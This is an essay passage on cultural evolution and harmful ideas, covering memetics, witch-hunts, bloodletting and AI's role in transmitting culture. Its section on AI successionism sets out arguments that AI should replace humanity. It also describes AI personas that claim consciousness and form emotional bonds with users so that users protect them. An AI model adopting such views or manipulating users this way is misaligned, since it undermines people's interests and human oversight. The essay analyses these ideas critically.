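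Some useless medicines can spread because they leave people ill. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled remedies that people adopt after seeing a sick person use them. Patients who take an effective remedy recover and stop using it, while those who take a useless one stay ill and keep using it in front of others. People are also more likely to give up on a useless remedy, but the longer time that others see it in use can more than offset this.

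Here is a simplified version. Say that a patient who uses any remedy converts 0.15 other patients a week.

| Remedy | Average weeks of use | New users per user |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the illness | 4 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 10 | 1.5 |
| Prolongs the illness | 14 | 2.1 |

Of the three remedies, the cure dies out while the other two spread, and the worst spreads fastest. The covariance between a remedy's spread and its benefit to patients is negative, even though no one is cheating anyone and no machine is involved. This is a clear human example of the hostile kind of selection that some writers fear from AI.

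The result depends on learners noticing who is taking a remedy, not who got better. If cured patients recommended their medicine for the next year, effective remedies would easily become more common than ineffective ones. The model therefore applies best to long illnesses that come and go, where it is hard to tell whether a treatment worked, and much less well to injuries such as a broken leg.

### Why families became smaller

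Low fertility is the case that dual-inheritance theorists discuss most. In a passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Richerson and Boyd argue that modern economies need managers, politicians and other educated professionals, who earn well and gain prestige. Others copy them, so beliefs that favour careers over large families spread. These beliefs spread further as schools and workplaces take over teaching from parents. Richerson and Boyd compare the possible result to a peacock's tail, which grew more extravagant as each generation of peahens preferred showier males.

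There is good evidence that people learn how many children to have from outside the family. A large Princeton University project on falling European birth rates found that the decline began under very different economic conditions, and that neighbouring regions with a common language and culture often started at about the same time. A more direct test of non-parental transmission comes from Brazil. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas as they gradually gained access to the Globo television network, whose soap operas featured many women with one child or none. After the signal reached an area, women there had fewer children than women in areas still without it.

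Economists explain the fall in birth rates differently. In a wage economy, education raises earnings, children cost more to raise, and fewer of them die, so parents do better to have small families and invest more in each child. Bleakley and Lange found support for this in the American South, where a campaign against hookworm began around 1910. Children without the parasite got more out of school, and birth rates then fell most where hookworm had been most common. There is no obvious reason why prestigious teachers or new ideas about families would have spread most in those same places.

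In a stronger form of the economic explanation, small families are not maladaptive, because better-educated children will give their parents more grandchildren. Swedish records are strong evidence against this. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. The children and grandchildren from small families did better in education and income, but there were fewer of them, and the gap in numbers did not close in later generations.

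Another cultural explanation is that people who move to cities talk less with relatives and more with friends and colleagues. If relatives encourage births more than friends do, customs that favour large families will slowly weaken, even if childless professionals have no prestige.

These explanations are compatible. Costs and wages probably explain much of why small families became attractive, while learning from others helps explain why some places changed before others with similar economies. But this makes low fertility a weak example of culture harming people. If couples have fewer children because children have become expensive and mostly survive, they are responding sensibly to their circumstances. Imitation then spreads a sensible response that reduces biological fitness but not welfare.

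### Whether imitation makes a population better off

A population whose members copy each other does not necessarily do better than one in which everyone has to find things out alone, even though copying saves effort. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* using an imaginary species called the snerdwump, in which some individuals work out for themselves how to behave and others copy a member of the previous generation.

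McElreath and Henrich give a simpler version. Correct behaviour is worth 10 points. Experimenters always find it but lose 2 points for the effort, so they score 8. Copiers score the full 10 if they copy someone whose behaviour is still correct, and zero otherwise. The environment changes in one generation out of ten, on average, and makes everything people knew useless.

| Share who copy | Copiers who behave correctly | Copiers' average score | Experimenters' score |
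|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9 | 8 |
| 56% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 64% | 6.4 | 8 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they copy has recently checked what works, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers learn from other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when 56% of the population do it, because copiers and experimenters then both score 8, the same as everyone scored before copying appeared. No one ends up better off, even though copying spread because it benefited each new copier.

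Rogers thought it was obvious that culture has helped people to live almost everywhere, and he listed four omissions that might explain why his model did not show this. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, nobody prefers behaviour that works, nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody considers how good the available information is when deciding whether to copy.

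The main reply to the paradox concerns the last of these. McElreath and Strimling credit it to Boyd and Richerson in 1995, and to Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda in 2007, who called it critical social learning. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and experiments only if it does not. In a population of such learners, everyone ends each generation behaving correctly. Nine times out of ten, what they copied still works and they score 10. Otherwise they lose 2 points by experimenting and score 8. Their average is 9.8 before accounting for checking, compared with 8 if everyone always experimented, so copying raises the population's average as long as checking takes off less than 1.8 points.

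Learning from parents can have the same effect, but only in the extreme case where it drives out every other strategy. McElreath and Strimling find that experimenters then become common only right after the environment changes, so the population benefits from their discoveries without the burden of constant experiments. In both cases the average rises because people experiment when it is useful and copy otherwise.

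This reply seems right to me for farming, hunting and toolmaking, where failure is usually visible, but it helps much less with heroin. A critical learner checks whether a behaviour seems to be working, and that check is misleading for the first year of heroin use. With a chronic illness, it may be inconclusive. So critical learning does offer a way out of Rogers's paradox, but it fails in the same cases where harmful customs spread best.

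### When machines do more of the teaching

If children and adults learn more from machines, the share they learn from parents falls. In the simple condition, this weakens one protection against customs that lead people to have fewer children. Whether those customs spread then depends mostly on b, which a machine teacher could raise or lower.

Suppose a custom reduces its holders' number of children by a fifth, and parents' share of learning falls from a half to a tenth. If machines make the custom 5% more likely to be copied, it goes from shrinking by 7.5% a generation to growing by 2.5%. If they make it 10% less likely to be copied, it still shrinks, but by 11% a generation instead of 15%. The custom lasts longer even though the machines discourage it, because they reduce copying by less than the custom reduces births. If they make it 30% less likely to be copied, it shrinks by 29% instead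 of 25%. To make up for the parents they replace, machines have to reduce the copying of a custom by at least the same percentage as the custom reduces births.

That comparison applies only to biological fitness. Learning from parents is a poor way to weed out customs that harm welfare, because it favours whatever the parents of large families believe. It does little to stop smoking, which usually kills late in life, and it helps spread the custom of pushing girls into early marriage. A machine that weakened that custom would lower birth rates and improve many lives. So a fall in parents' share of teaching does not by itself show that culture is becoming worse for people.

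Machines could also inform people better than friends and neighbours do in the cases where people learn badly from each other. Someone offered heroin at a party can see only how the other guests look that night, but a chatbot can describe what happened to users over the following twenty years. A neighbour may not notice patients who recover and stop talking about their illness, but a clinical trial counts them, and a machine can report the results. But a machine that learned about a remedy mainly from what patients write online might repeat the mistake in Tanaka, Kendal and Laland's model, since people who stay ill have more reason to keep writing.

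Rogers's model suggests a further distinction, between machines that make copying easier and machines that make it easier to find out what is true. Suppose experimenting reduces an individual's fitness by half the benefit of behaving correctly, copying reduces it by a fifth of that benefit, and the environment changes one generation in ten. About 85% of Rogers's population will behave correctly. If copying no longer reduces fitness, more individuals copy, and the share behaving correctly falls to about 78%. Average fitness stays the same, because in this model it depends only on how much fitness individuals lose by experimenting. If that loss then falls from 50% of the benefit to 30%, the share behaving correctly rises to about 89%, and average fitness rises too.

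A chatbot can make copying easier, as when a student asks it for an answer and writes it down. It can also make checking easier, as when a farmer uses it to plan a field trial or find the flaw in a salesman's claims. Rogers's percentages are not forecasts, because they describe an imaginary species after many generations and because people can improve on what they copy. But they are a reason to study how people use machine teachers as well as how accurate the machines are. An accurate machine could still leave a population worse informed in the long run if people stopped testing things for themselves and the world then changed.

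Dual-inheritance theory cannot predict which effect will be larger, because its equations take v, b and the effort of checking as given. Researchers would have to measure these, for example by offering learners several versions of a practice, some harmful and some not, and comparing which ones they adopt from a parent, a friend and a chatbot. The most informative practices would be those whose harm takes years to appear, because people are worst at rejecting these on their own.

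## Ideas as parasites

In dual-inheritance theory, harmful customs spread because people's habits of learning usually serve them well but sometimes fail. *Memetics*, which began with the biologist Richard Dawkins, makes the stronger claim that over many rounds of copying, a cultural variant can build up features that help it spread but do nothing for the people who hold it. Some ideas would then resemble tapeworms, whose bodies are adapted solely to living inside other animals.

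In *Memes*, the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argues that evolution needs *replicators*, things that give rise to copies of themselves, with occasional errors that affect how many further copies appear. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots are too. He named these cultural replicators *memes*. By calling them selfish, he meant only that the versions we see are the ones whose effects led to more copies.

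Dawkins gave a harmless example in a note he added in 1989. Robert Burns wrote "for auld lang syne", but most people now sing "for the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the extra words spread because the *s* and *k* in "sake" are penetrating consonants. If nineteen people sing the correct words and one person gets them wrong, a child trying to join in will hear the mistake most clearly. On this account, the new line became common because it was easy to hear, even though it does nothing for the singers and they do not prefer it.

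Dawkins reasons about religion in the same way. He says the threat of hell keeps people observant because it frightens them, and he doubts that priests were clever enough to have planned it. Celibacy could spread if unmarried priests have more time to influence young people, although a gene for celibacy would normally die out. These examples are weaker than the song because priests can see for themselves that fear works, and Dawkins mentions that the need for time has served as an official reason for celibacy.

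The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the question "who benefits?" central to memetics. The answer may be a person, a group or only the cultural variant itself. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, uses the equation E=mc² to show where the question is useful. Physicists use the equation because it works, and memetics adds nothing to that explanation. But physics alone cannot explain why the equation, unlike Newton's F=ma, also appears on T-shirts and is passed on mostly by people who have only a vague idea what it means. Dennett thinks psychologists, historians and others can take up the "meme's-eye view" when it helps, without founding a separate science of memes.

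### A replicator copied by machines

The psychologist Susan Blackmore extended the theory to computers in *Temes* (2010), which proposes that digital information copied, varied and selected by machines is emerging as a third replicator, after genes and memes. She called this information *temes* and later renamed it in *Tremes*. In her account, genes built brains that could imitate, which allowed culture to evolve, and people then built computers, which could allow digital information to evolve too.

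The machine has to carry out all three steps, copying, varying and selecting. A photocopier doesn't qualify because people decide what it copies. In 2010 people still did most of the varying and selecting, and Blackmore's best examples were search engines and programs that recombined old texts. Her proposal is an early version of the premise that AI systems can take over every human role in cultural evolution. She expected people to matter less and less as these machines used more energy, and thought people might end up doing little more than supplying that energy.

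However, a new replicator need not be harmful. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) accepts that memes can be good, bad or neutral for people. Anyone making the argument about AI must therefore explain how an idea could acquire features that harm its hosts.

### Millikan's challenge

The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubted that this happens. In this debate, a thing's purpose is the effect that explains why it exists in its present form. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its purpose. The equipment people use to learn from each other has two kinds of purpose. Natural selection shaped it to help them survive and reproduce, and people use it to get what they want. It sometimes goes wrong, but Millikan saw no reason to think its failures would systematically produce "memes with purposes of a different kind".

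Heroin use illustrates a serious challenge to the view of ideas as parasites. People take heroin because they want the experience, and the drug's chemistry explains why it appeals to them. The damage is a side effect. Calling heroin use a selfish meme adds nothing to this explanation.

Dennett replies that biology has solved the same problem. The lancet fluke, a parasitic worm, drives an infected ant up a blade of grass. The climb helps the fluke reproduce but does the ant no good. Flukes that caused this climb left more descendants, so the ability spread and improved, although no fluke understands what it is doing. Dennett says that a meme can evolve in the same mindless way. This comparison shows that ideas could have purposes of their own, but flukes pass on their genes very accurately, and it is disputed whether ideas do anything comparable.

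Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, take a narrower view of cultural parasites. They reject *panmemetics*, the view that human culture is nothing but a swarm of selfish memes. They also reject the view that every biologically maladaptive cultural variant is a parasite. Contraception is maladaptive in this sense but not a parasite, because inventors designed its features to give couples the smaller families they want.

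A *cultural parasite* is a variant that harms its hosts' interests and whose features exist because they helped it spread. The extra words in "Auld Lang Syne" meet the second condition but harm nobody. Heroin use harms its hosts, but explaining its appeal doesn't require a history of selection among versions of the custom.

Boudry and Hofhuis think that certain systems of false belief meet both conditions. A false belief can lead people to act in ways that don't achieve their aims. A farmer who burns a neighbour as a witch to stop the hail wants to protect his crops, but the burning cannot protect them. If hail falls again, he may conclude that there are more witches. His wish to protect his crops then sustains the belief, even though it serves him badly.

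### How witch trials led to more witch trials

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but in the fifteenth century people in the western Alps began to combine it with other fears into what historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) point out in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* that the parts of this concept worked well together to keep trials going.

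| Belief | Effect on a hunt |
|---|---|
| A pact with the Devil lets witches cause disease, kill livestock and destroy harvests | Many kinds of misfortune can start an investigation |
| Witches gather at a *sabbat*, a secret night-time meeting to worship the Devil | Every witch must have seen others, so interrogators demand names |
| Witches can fly to distant sabbats | Suspects can name people from other towns |
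| Witchcraft is an exceptional crime | Courts drop the usual limits on torture, and more suspects confess and name accomplices |

Arithmetic shows how much these beliefs could matter together. Interrogators had usually settled for up to 20 names from a suspect, but in the trials around Trier, in western Germany, one suspect named 60. Suppose, using invented percentages, that courts arrest 5% of the people named and 90% of those arrested confess under torture. If each suspect who confesses names 20 people, each confession leads to 0.9 more, so ten initial confessions lead to about 100 in all. If each names 60, each confession leads to 2.7 more, and the fifth round alone would bring over 1,400, though a real town would run out of suspects or stop the trials first. If courts restricted torture so that only 20% confessed, even 60 names each would lead to only 0.6 more, and the hunt would end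 after about 25 confessions.

The Trier hunt, around 1590, followed years of terrible weather. A boy said he had visited a sabbat and described the people he had seen there, and the authorities relaxed their standards of proof. Hundreds of people burned at the stake, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. Within decades, those who kept the city's records wrote about the hunt with anguish, and Trier never again held trials on that scale.

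The hunt became a model elsewhere. News sheets, sermons and chronicles reported it across Germany and beyond, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a well-known manual on prosecuting witches. Readers learned that sabbats were enormous, that children could be witnesses and that courts should accept weak proof. Large hunts followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all tended to imagine a small dance nearby with a few witches, and trials there rarely led to more than a few executions.

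Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that the concept of witchcraft evolved. Beliefs about witches varied from place to place, and those that happened to produce large hunts attracted more attention. More people therefore adopted these beliefs, and some of those people held large hunts of their own. After several rounds of this, the concept looked as if someone had designed it to keep hunts going.

Some people did try to design the concept of witchcraft. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* to persuade others to hunt witches. Yet he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in persecutions followed. Historians have suggested that the book's scholarly format left no room for the sabbat, or that Kramer disliked the idea because sabbats also included men. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how useful it would be. This is good evidence that no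 mastermind designed the concept, since one of Europe's most determined witch-hunters overlooked what was probably its most effective part.

### Who gained from the hunts

Many scholars have tried to explain witch-hunts by looking for people who benefited from them. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper saw witch-hunting as a tool of the late medieval Church that later proved useful in wars between Catholics and Protestants. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought that the rich used witches to divert the anger of the poor. Robert Muchembled argued that city elites used the hunts to break the authority of older women in peasant villages, and Anne Barstow argued that men used them to keep women subordinate. Other scholars suspected that persecutors wanted their victims' money, or thought that attacking a common enemy relieved tensions within a community.

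According to Hofhuis and Boudry, specialists have largely abandoned all of these as general explanations. The persecutors wrote a great deal about the danger of witches and nothing about oppressing the poor or disciplining peasants. This is weak evidence, because people can hide their motives or be unaware of them. However, a hidden purpose should show in the choice of victims, and the hunts were erratic. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations. Persecutors and victims were sometimes both Catholic or both members of the elite. The property of the dead rarely went to the persecutors, and trials were expensive. Large hunts did not relieve tensions, but left whole towns frightened and divided.

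Individual people could still have had reasons to keep a hunt going. A suspect under torture could hope to stop the pain by naming someone, and a judge with doubts may have feared that voicing them would make him a suspect. So a hunt could continue even though it made nearly everyone worse off, because each person was avoiding a more immediate harm. This explanation is a serious rival to the memetic account of why hunts were hard to stop, but it does not explain why the concept of witchcraft came to include large sabbats and long-distance flight.

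Hofhuis and Boudry consider two other evolutionary explanations. Cultural group selection would require communities that hunted witches to do better than others, but large hunts damaged the communities that held them and seldom happened twice in the same place. They think neutral drift is unlikely because the concept's parts fit together too well to have arisen by chance.

Their case against drift is the weaker of the two, because it is easy to see in hindsight how the successful parts of a concept fitted together. To show that selection favoured those parts, historians would also need to count the versions that failed, including rarely reprinted manuals that left out large sabbats.

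### Explanation or redescription

The philosopher of biology Margaret Farrell, in the Nautilus article *Why Did Witch Hunts Go Viral?* (2019), objects that memetics only restates what everyone already knows. Witch trials led to more trials because courts tortured suspects to get the names of others, and calling the beliefs selfish puts this in Darwinian terms without explaining anything more.

Farrell is right about the course of a single hunt, and the arithmetic above does not rely on memes. But Hofhuis and Boudry also make a claim about how the concept of witchcraft changed between hunts. If they are right, beliefs that had accidentally made one hunt larger should appear more often in later manuals and confessions, and reports of small trials should have had less influence. A historian could check this by dating the appearance of each belief in each region. It would count against their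 claim if belief in large sabbats became common just as quickly in places that had received no news of a large hunt. The dates would need careful interpretation, because persecutions often began years after the new ideas reached a place (Prosocial World, 2023).

Farrell suggests two alternatives, the first of which is conformity. Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people often agree with a group about the length of a line even when the group is plainly wrong, so perhaps only a few people in each town really believed in the witches and others went along. The second is to use epidemiologists' equations for disease without mentioning memes. Farrell admits that neither explains why these beliefs in particular spread so well. Conformity would have supported any belief that enough people seemed to hold, including the belief that sabbats were small.

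Memetics in general has been less successful than in this one case. *The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021) reports that memes have largely disappeared from mainstream social science, with Dennett as a significant exception. Aunger, in *What's the matter with memes?*, blames the lack of a useful definition. If the term covers habits, songs, pots, the contents of brains and whole religions, it is too broad to explain anything. He found almost no experiments or new observations that had come from the theory, apart from some work on birdsong.

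The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams is more sympathetic but has a similar worry. In *The Case for Memetics*, he says it is almost true by definition that surviving memes have features that helped them survive. He guesses that researchers could do perhaps 95% of their work without the meme's-eye view, because what spreads is usually also good for people, but would need it for the other 5%. That is a reasonable role for memetics, but anyone who calls an idea a parasite must first show that it belongs to the 5%.

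The lack of an agreed unit of culture is less of a problem than critics have claimed. No one, including Dawkins, has been able to say whether a symphony is one meme or many. But a researcher can still count large sabbats to find out whether they became more common, without deciding how many memes witchcraft contains.

### Does culture copy accurately enough?

The objection about accuracy is more serious, because features can build up only if they survive copying. Suppose a version of witchcraft with large sabbats wins 1.2 new believers for each existing one, but a quarter of the new believers forget the sabbats or leave them out. Each believer in the full version then produces only 0.9 new ones, so that version dies out even though it attracts more people than its rivals.

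Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" here, since scientists change ideas whenever they pass them on. The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed this objection in *An Epidemiology of Representations*, where he denies that communication works like a photocopier. He adds in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that even a chain of very similar copies, each causing the next, may not be memetic inheritance.

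Sperber argues that stable traditions do not show that people copy accurately, and he illustrates this with drawings. If people copy a random scribble one after another, it soon becomes unrecognisable. If they copy a slightly crooked five-pointed star, the drawings stay much the same or improve, because everyone recognises a star and draws the one they already know. The later stars resemble the earlier ones without much copying. Sperber instead explains such stability by cultural attraction, the tendency of minds to reconstruct what they learn in similar directions.

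Blackmore reports a useful reply by Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote the witch-hunt papers. Boudry distinguishes evoking information a person already has from extracting information that is new to them. A yawn that sets off another transmits nothing new, but a reader who learns a surprising fact from a book has received it from the book, however much background knowledge they needed to understand it. Witchcraft involved both processes. Most Europeans already feared the Devil and harmful magic, but a judge who read in a manual that children make good witnesses could learn something he had never thought of.

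Aunger cites work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showing that traditions can last and improve across a population even if individuals copy badly, provided that people share a tendency to favour particular versions. This means that culture can evolve without accurate individual copying, but it does not necessarily support memetics. If shared tendencies mostly determine which features survive, those features will reflect human minds more than the history of copying.

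Part of the objection does not apply to digital copying. Aunger sets four conditions for a replicator: the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles the original, the resemblance comes from information in the original, and the two exist together for a time. A copied computer file meets all four conditions. Print had already brought culture closer to this standard, since everyone who read the same edition of a witch-hunting manual saw the same words.

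But Aunger points out that a book serves only as a template from which readers reconstruct the author's ideas, and the same is true of a text on a screen. A million people can receive identical files and come away with different beliefs. A language model that learns from a text also doesn't usually keep an exact copy, and it may later express the same idea in new words or a slightly different idea.

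A computer virus is copied exactly, and the machine then executes it exactly, without reinterpreting it. An AI agent that follows written instructions is an intermediate case, because the instructions can be copied exactly but the agent still has to interpret them. The accuracy objection is therefore weak against programs and copied text, but it still applies to the ideas that people and AI systems take from them.

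### The belief that AI should succeed humanity

*AI successionism* is the view that AI systems should eventually take humanity's place, or at least that it would be good if they did. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains its appeal in memetic terms. Successionism is a harder case than witchcraft because nobody has settled whether it is true, whereas historians know that the belief in flying witches was false.

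Those who hold this view have a strong case. If what matters about people is that they can think, feel, create and care for one another, it should not matter whether a mind runs on neurons or chips. AI systems may one day have these abilities to a greater degree than people do. Preferring humans merely because they are human would then be a prejudice, much like racism. The roboticist Hans Moravec calls such machines "mind children", and parents do not usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive and surpass them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks people should guide and teach AI as they do their children, without treating it as a machine to control.

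Some successionists appeal to physics or to the inevitability of progress, but successionism does not depend on either. A sympathetic commenter on *Alignment and Succession* rejects maximising intelligence or any other single quantity, and compares succession to replacing some poor forests with a far better one while keeping others for variety.

Kulveit thinks successionism relieves distress that has several sources. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, yet many know the arguments that their work could end in disaster. They may also feel sad that human skills will become obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history and believe from experience that technology makes life better. Successionism resolves all these tensions by making the builders heroes of a story that ends well. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce such ideologies by recombining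 older ideas, such as guilt about the environment and the wish to extend moral concern to new groups.

AI systems can also spread the view. Kulveit argues that in unmoderated settings, selection favours AI characters, such as the so-called spiral personas, that claim to be conscious and form emotional bonds with users, because users then give them time and protection. AI companies create an opposing pressure by training their systems to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. It is unclear which pressure is stronger.

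None of this shows that successionism is false. Kulveit believes it is false and dangerous, but he sets the question of its truth aside. People can accept a true belief because it comforts them. A patient may believe that her tumour is harmless because she cannot bear the alternative, but only a biopsy can show whether she is right.

An account of how a belief spreads can still change how much weight other people's agreement deserves. Suppose someone thinks successionism is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that a researcher she respects has adopted it. If the researcher had a 10% chance of adopting it whether or not it was true, the news is no evidence and her odds should stay even. If the researcher had a 20% chance of adopting it if true and a 10% chance if false, her odds should rise to two to one in favour. If Kulveit's account is correct, her situation is closer to the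 first case. That gives her a reason to ignore the researcher's conversion, but not to reject the researcher's arguments.

If being comforting counted against a belief, it would also count against the opposite view. People who fear replacement may find it comforting to believe that machines can never matter morally, or that AI will never become capable enough to replace them. Kulveit himself thinks both flat denials are poor defences.

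Opponents of successionism can refute it only by answering its arguments directly. One crucial question is whether the successors would be conscious, since a world of intelligent machines that feel nothing might contain nothing of value. In an appendix, Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that nobody alive has the right to decide otherwise on behalf of all later generations. He accuses successionists of arguing that *some* succession might be good and then concluding that the kind we are likely to get would be good.

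Without such arguments, calling the view a parasite assumes that it is wrong. Boudry and Hofhuis apply the idea to systems of *false* belief, so a critic who uses their account must first show that successionism is false. The label also makes it easier to treat believers as patients instead of answering their arguments. Quillette's *Why Mind Viruses Are Real* (2024) acknowledges the objection that calling beliefs mind viruses can demonise the people who hold them.

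Kulveit's account of how successionism spreads also needs its own evidence. He expects the painful feelings to be strongest among people close to AI development, which would make successionism more common among them. But it could also be more common among them because they know more about AI, or because they joined the field already admiring it. A better test would follow the same people over time. If Kulveit is right, those who feel most troubled by their work should be the most likely to become successionists later, and those who leave the field should be more likely to give up the view.

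## Whether human judgement filters out harmful ideas

An idea can act as a parasite only if people accept it, and some critics of memetics, including Dan Sperber, think people are much harder to fool than the comparison with tapeworms suggests. With Nicolas Claidière, Olivier Morin, Hugo Mercier and others, Sperber has helped develop cultural attraction theory, which describes how minds rebuild the ideas they meet, and the theory of epistemic vigilance, which describes how people decide whether to believe them. If both theories are right, human judgement has done much to keep culture tolerable, and it will continue to do so wherever people are among an idea's hosts.

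### How minds rebuild what they hear

People who copy a slightly crooked star keep drawing stars because they already know the shape, and Sperber thinks many stories and customs last for the same reason. If most people change a story in the same direction, its versions become more like one form, which researchers call an attractor.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent ghosts. As Boyd and Richerson recount in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyer argues that Fang children learn very little of this belief from others. Once they hear that ghosts are beings with minds, they assume without being taught that ghosts can see and have desires. Californians who believe in angels assume the same about angels.

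Suppose a story has two versions, A and B, and every teller has one listener. At each retelling, 30% of those who heard A tell B instead, while 10% of those who heard B tell A. If everyone starts with A, B's share is 30% after one retelling, 48% after two and about 75% after ten. If everyone starts with B, its share also falls to about 75%. B becomes the more common version even though its tellers attract no more listeners than A's. In Price's equation, this change belongs entirely to the second term, which covers alterations made in copying.

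The theory gives some reason to doubt that machine-made culture could lead people to believe just anything. People still have to interpret a variant that suits AI systems before it affects what they believe, and they will change it towards forms they find natural. But these are forms that are easy to understand and remember, which may or may not be good for them.

### How people check what they are told

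*Epistemic vigilance* is the set of mental processes people use to judge what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Sperber and Mercier argue that evolution should have produced such checks. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and people who ignored all speech would do better than people who listened. Since people still listen to each other, they must be able to reject enough falsehoods to make listening worthwhile.

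*Truth-making institutions* explains puzzling features of divination, oaths and ordeals through vigilance and people's efforts to recruit allies. For example, villagers may suspect a healer of a grudge if he simply names a thief. If he throws bones and reads the name from the way they land, he seems to have no say in the answer. The villagers have checked the source sensibly, but the accusation is no more likely to be true.

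Many people profess absurd beliefs, which seems to count against this theory, but Mercier replies that they often do not act on them. In 2016 a false story spread that senior Democrats were holding children captive in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free them. Most of the others who said they believed the story did not try to help, although anyone who really thought children were imprisoned nearby surely would. Repeating the story took no effort and might please their friends. On this view, people are much more careful about beliefs that would require a sacrifice, so the number of people who profess a harmful idea is a poor guide to the harm it does. Even so, people who only repeat such an idea can spread it to someone who will act on it, as they did to the man with the rifle.

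### Why some credulity may be unavoidable

Boyd and Richerson think people can only be so careful about what they copy. Their example is a young Aleut learning to build a kayak, which has to be light, fast and safe in freezing seas. He can try one or two changes to the design, but he cannot test every choice of frame, joint and animal skin, so he copies nearly all of what his father and cousins do. He has to learn about lamps, clothing, marriage and spirits with the same mind, and natural selection cannot give him a separate way to detect bad advice about each. Boyd and Richerson compare his judgement to the sense of taste. Bitterness is a useful warning of poison, but many poisons are not bitter and some bitter plants are medicines.

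They conclude that people can get the benefits of culture only by accepting most of what they see around them, which leaves them open to harmful customs. Suppose a child meets 90 useful customs worth 1 point each and 10 harmful ones that take away 3 points each. A child who accepts them all ends up with 60 points. A suspicious child who rejects eight of the harmful customs but also half of the useful ones ends up with 39. If each harmful custom takes away 10 points instead, the trusting child ends up with −10 and the suspicious one with 25.

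So suspicion makes more sense than trust only when mistakes are severe. This suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. People could sensibly copy most things and become wary only when they expect a large loss, as Mercier thinks they do. They would then be most at risk from customs whose serious harm is hard to see.

Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, disputes the idea that people evolved a special readiness to copy culture. Infants who watch an adult needlessly tap a box before opening it will often tap it too. But they reliably treat such actions as useful only if the adult performs them in a communicative way, as a teacher would. They therefore assume that someone who shows them something has a reason, rather than copying blindly. Scott-Phillips adds that culture may be a by-product of minds that evolved for dealing with a few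 people at a time, just as diseases spread through bodies that did not evolve to spread them. This is a good objection to Boyd and Richerson's account of where credulity comes from. It is weaker evidence that people are safe from harmful ideas, because the infants still learn a useless action.

### Bloodletting

For more than 2,000 years, European doctors and their patients acted on the belief that drawing blood could treat almost everything. In 1799 George Washington asked to be bled for a throat infection. His doctors took about 3.75 litres within ten hours, and he died.

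Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, compared three explanations for why bloodletting was so widespread: that it worked, that prestigious ancient physicians recommended it, and that people find it intuitively attractive. Anthropologists have recorded therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures, on every inhabited continent. In a sample of one culture from each of 60 major cultural areas, 15 practised it, so people probably invented it many times. Many of the cultures that practised it had no connection with the physicians of ancient Greece. They also used it for different illnesses, so it is unlikely to have spread because it cured something.

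Of 14 cultures with detailed descriptions of bloodletting, ten explicitly mention letting out bad blood, and in 11 people at least sometimes cut at the place that hurts.

Miton and colleagues then asked Americans to pass stories along chains, with each person retelling what the last had told. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that survived best in the chains were also the most common worldwide. When a story had the healer cut away from the pain, people tended to move the cut to the sore spot, but they seldom did the reverse. In a third experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting.

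The Americans who retold the stories were not copying local healers, since Americans today do not practise bloodletting, so attraction convincingly explains why the idea keeps appearing. It explains less convincingly why patients agreed to the treatment, because retelling a story, unlike being bled, is painless. Prestige probably helped persuade them. Europe is the only continent where cutting away from the pain was more common than cutting near it, and European doctors followed Galen, who linked particular blood vessels to particular organs. Respected authorities seem to have kept the practice away from its most intuitive form for centuries, which fits Boyd and Richerson's view of how much people take on trust.

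Patients had good reason to be vigilant, but the harm from bloodletting was hard to see. Suppose 80% of people with a certain fever recover without treatment and 70% recover after bloodletting. A doctor who treats 20 patients will see about 14 get better, which looks like success. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, he would need about 290 treated patients and 290 untreated ones. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients systematically and found that bloodletting did not help. Some of his colleagues were unwilling to let another doctor's numbers overrule their own experience that the treatment seemed to work.

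### How much AI can change people's minds

The checks that people use evolved for conversation with other people, and large experiments have now tested them in conversation with AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

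Filling the conversation with facts and evidence, or with statements that sounded like them, made AI more persuasive by a much larger margin than tailoring its arguments to each person. Tailoring, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

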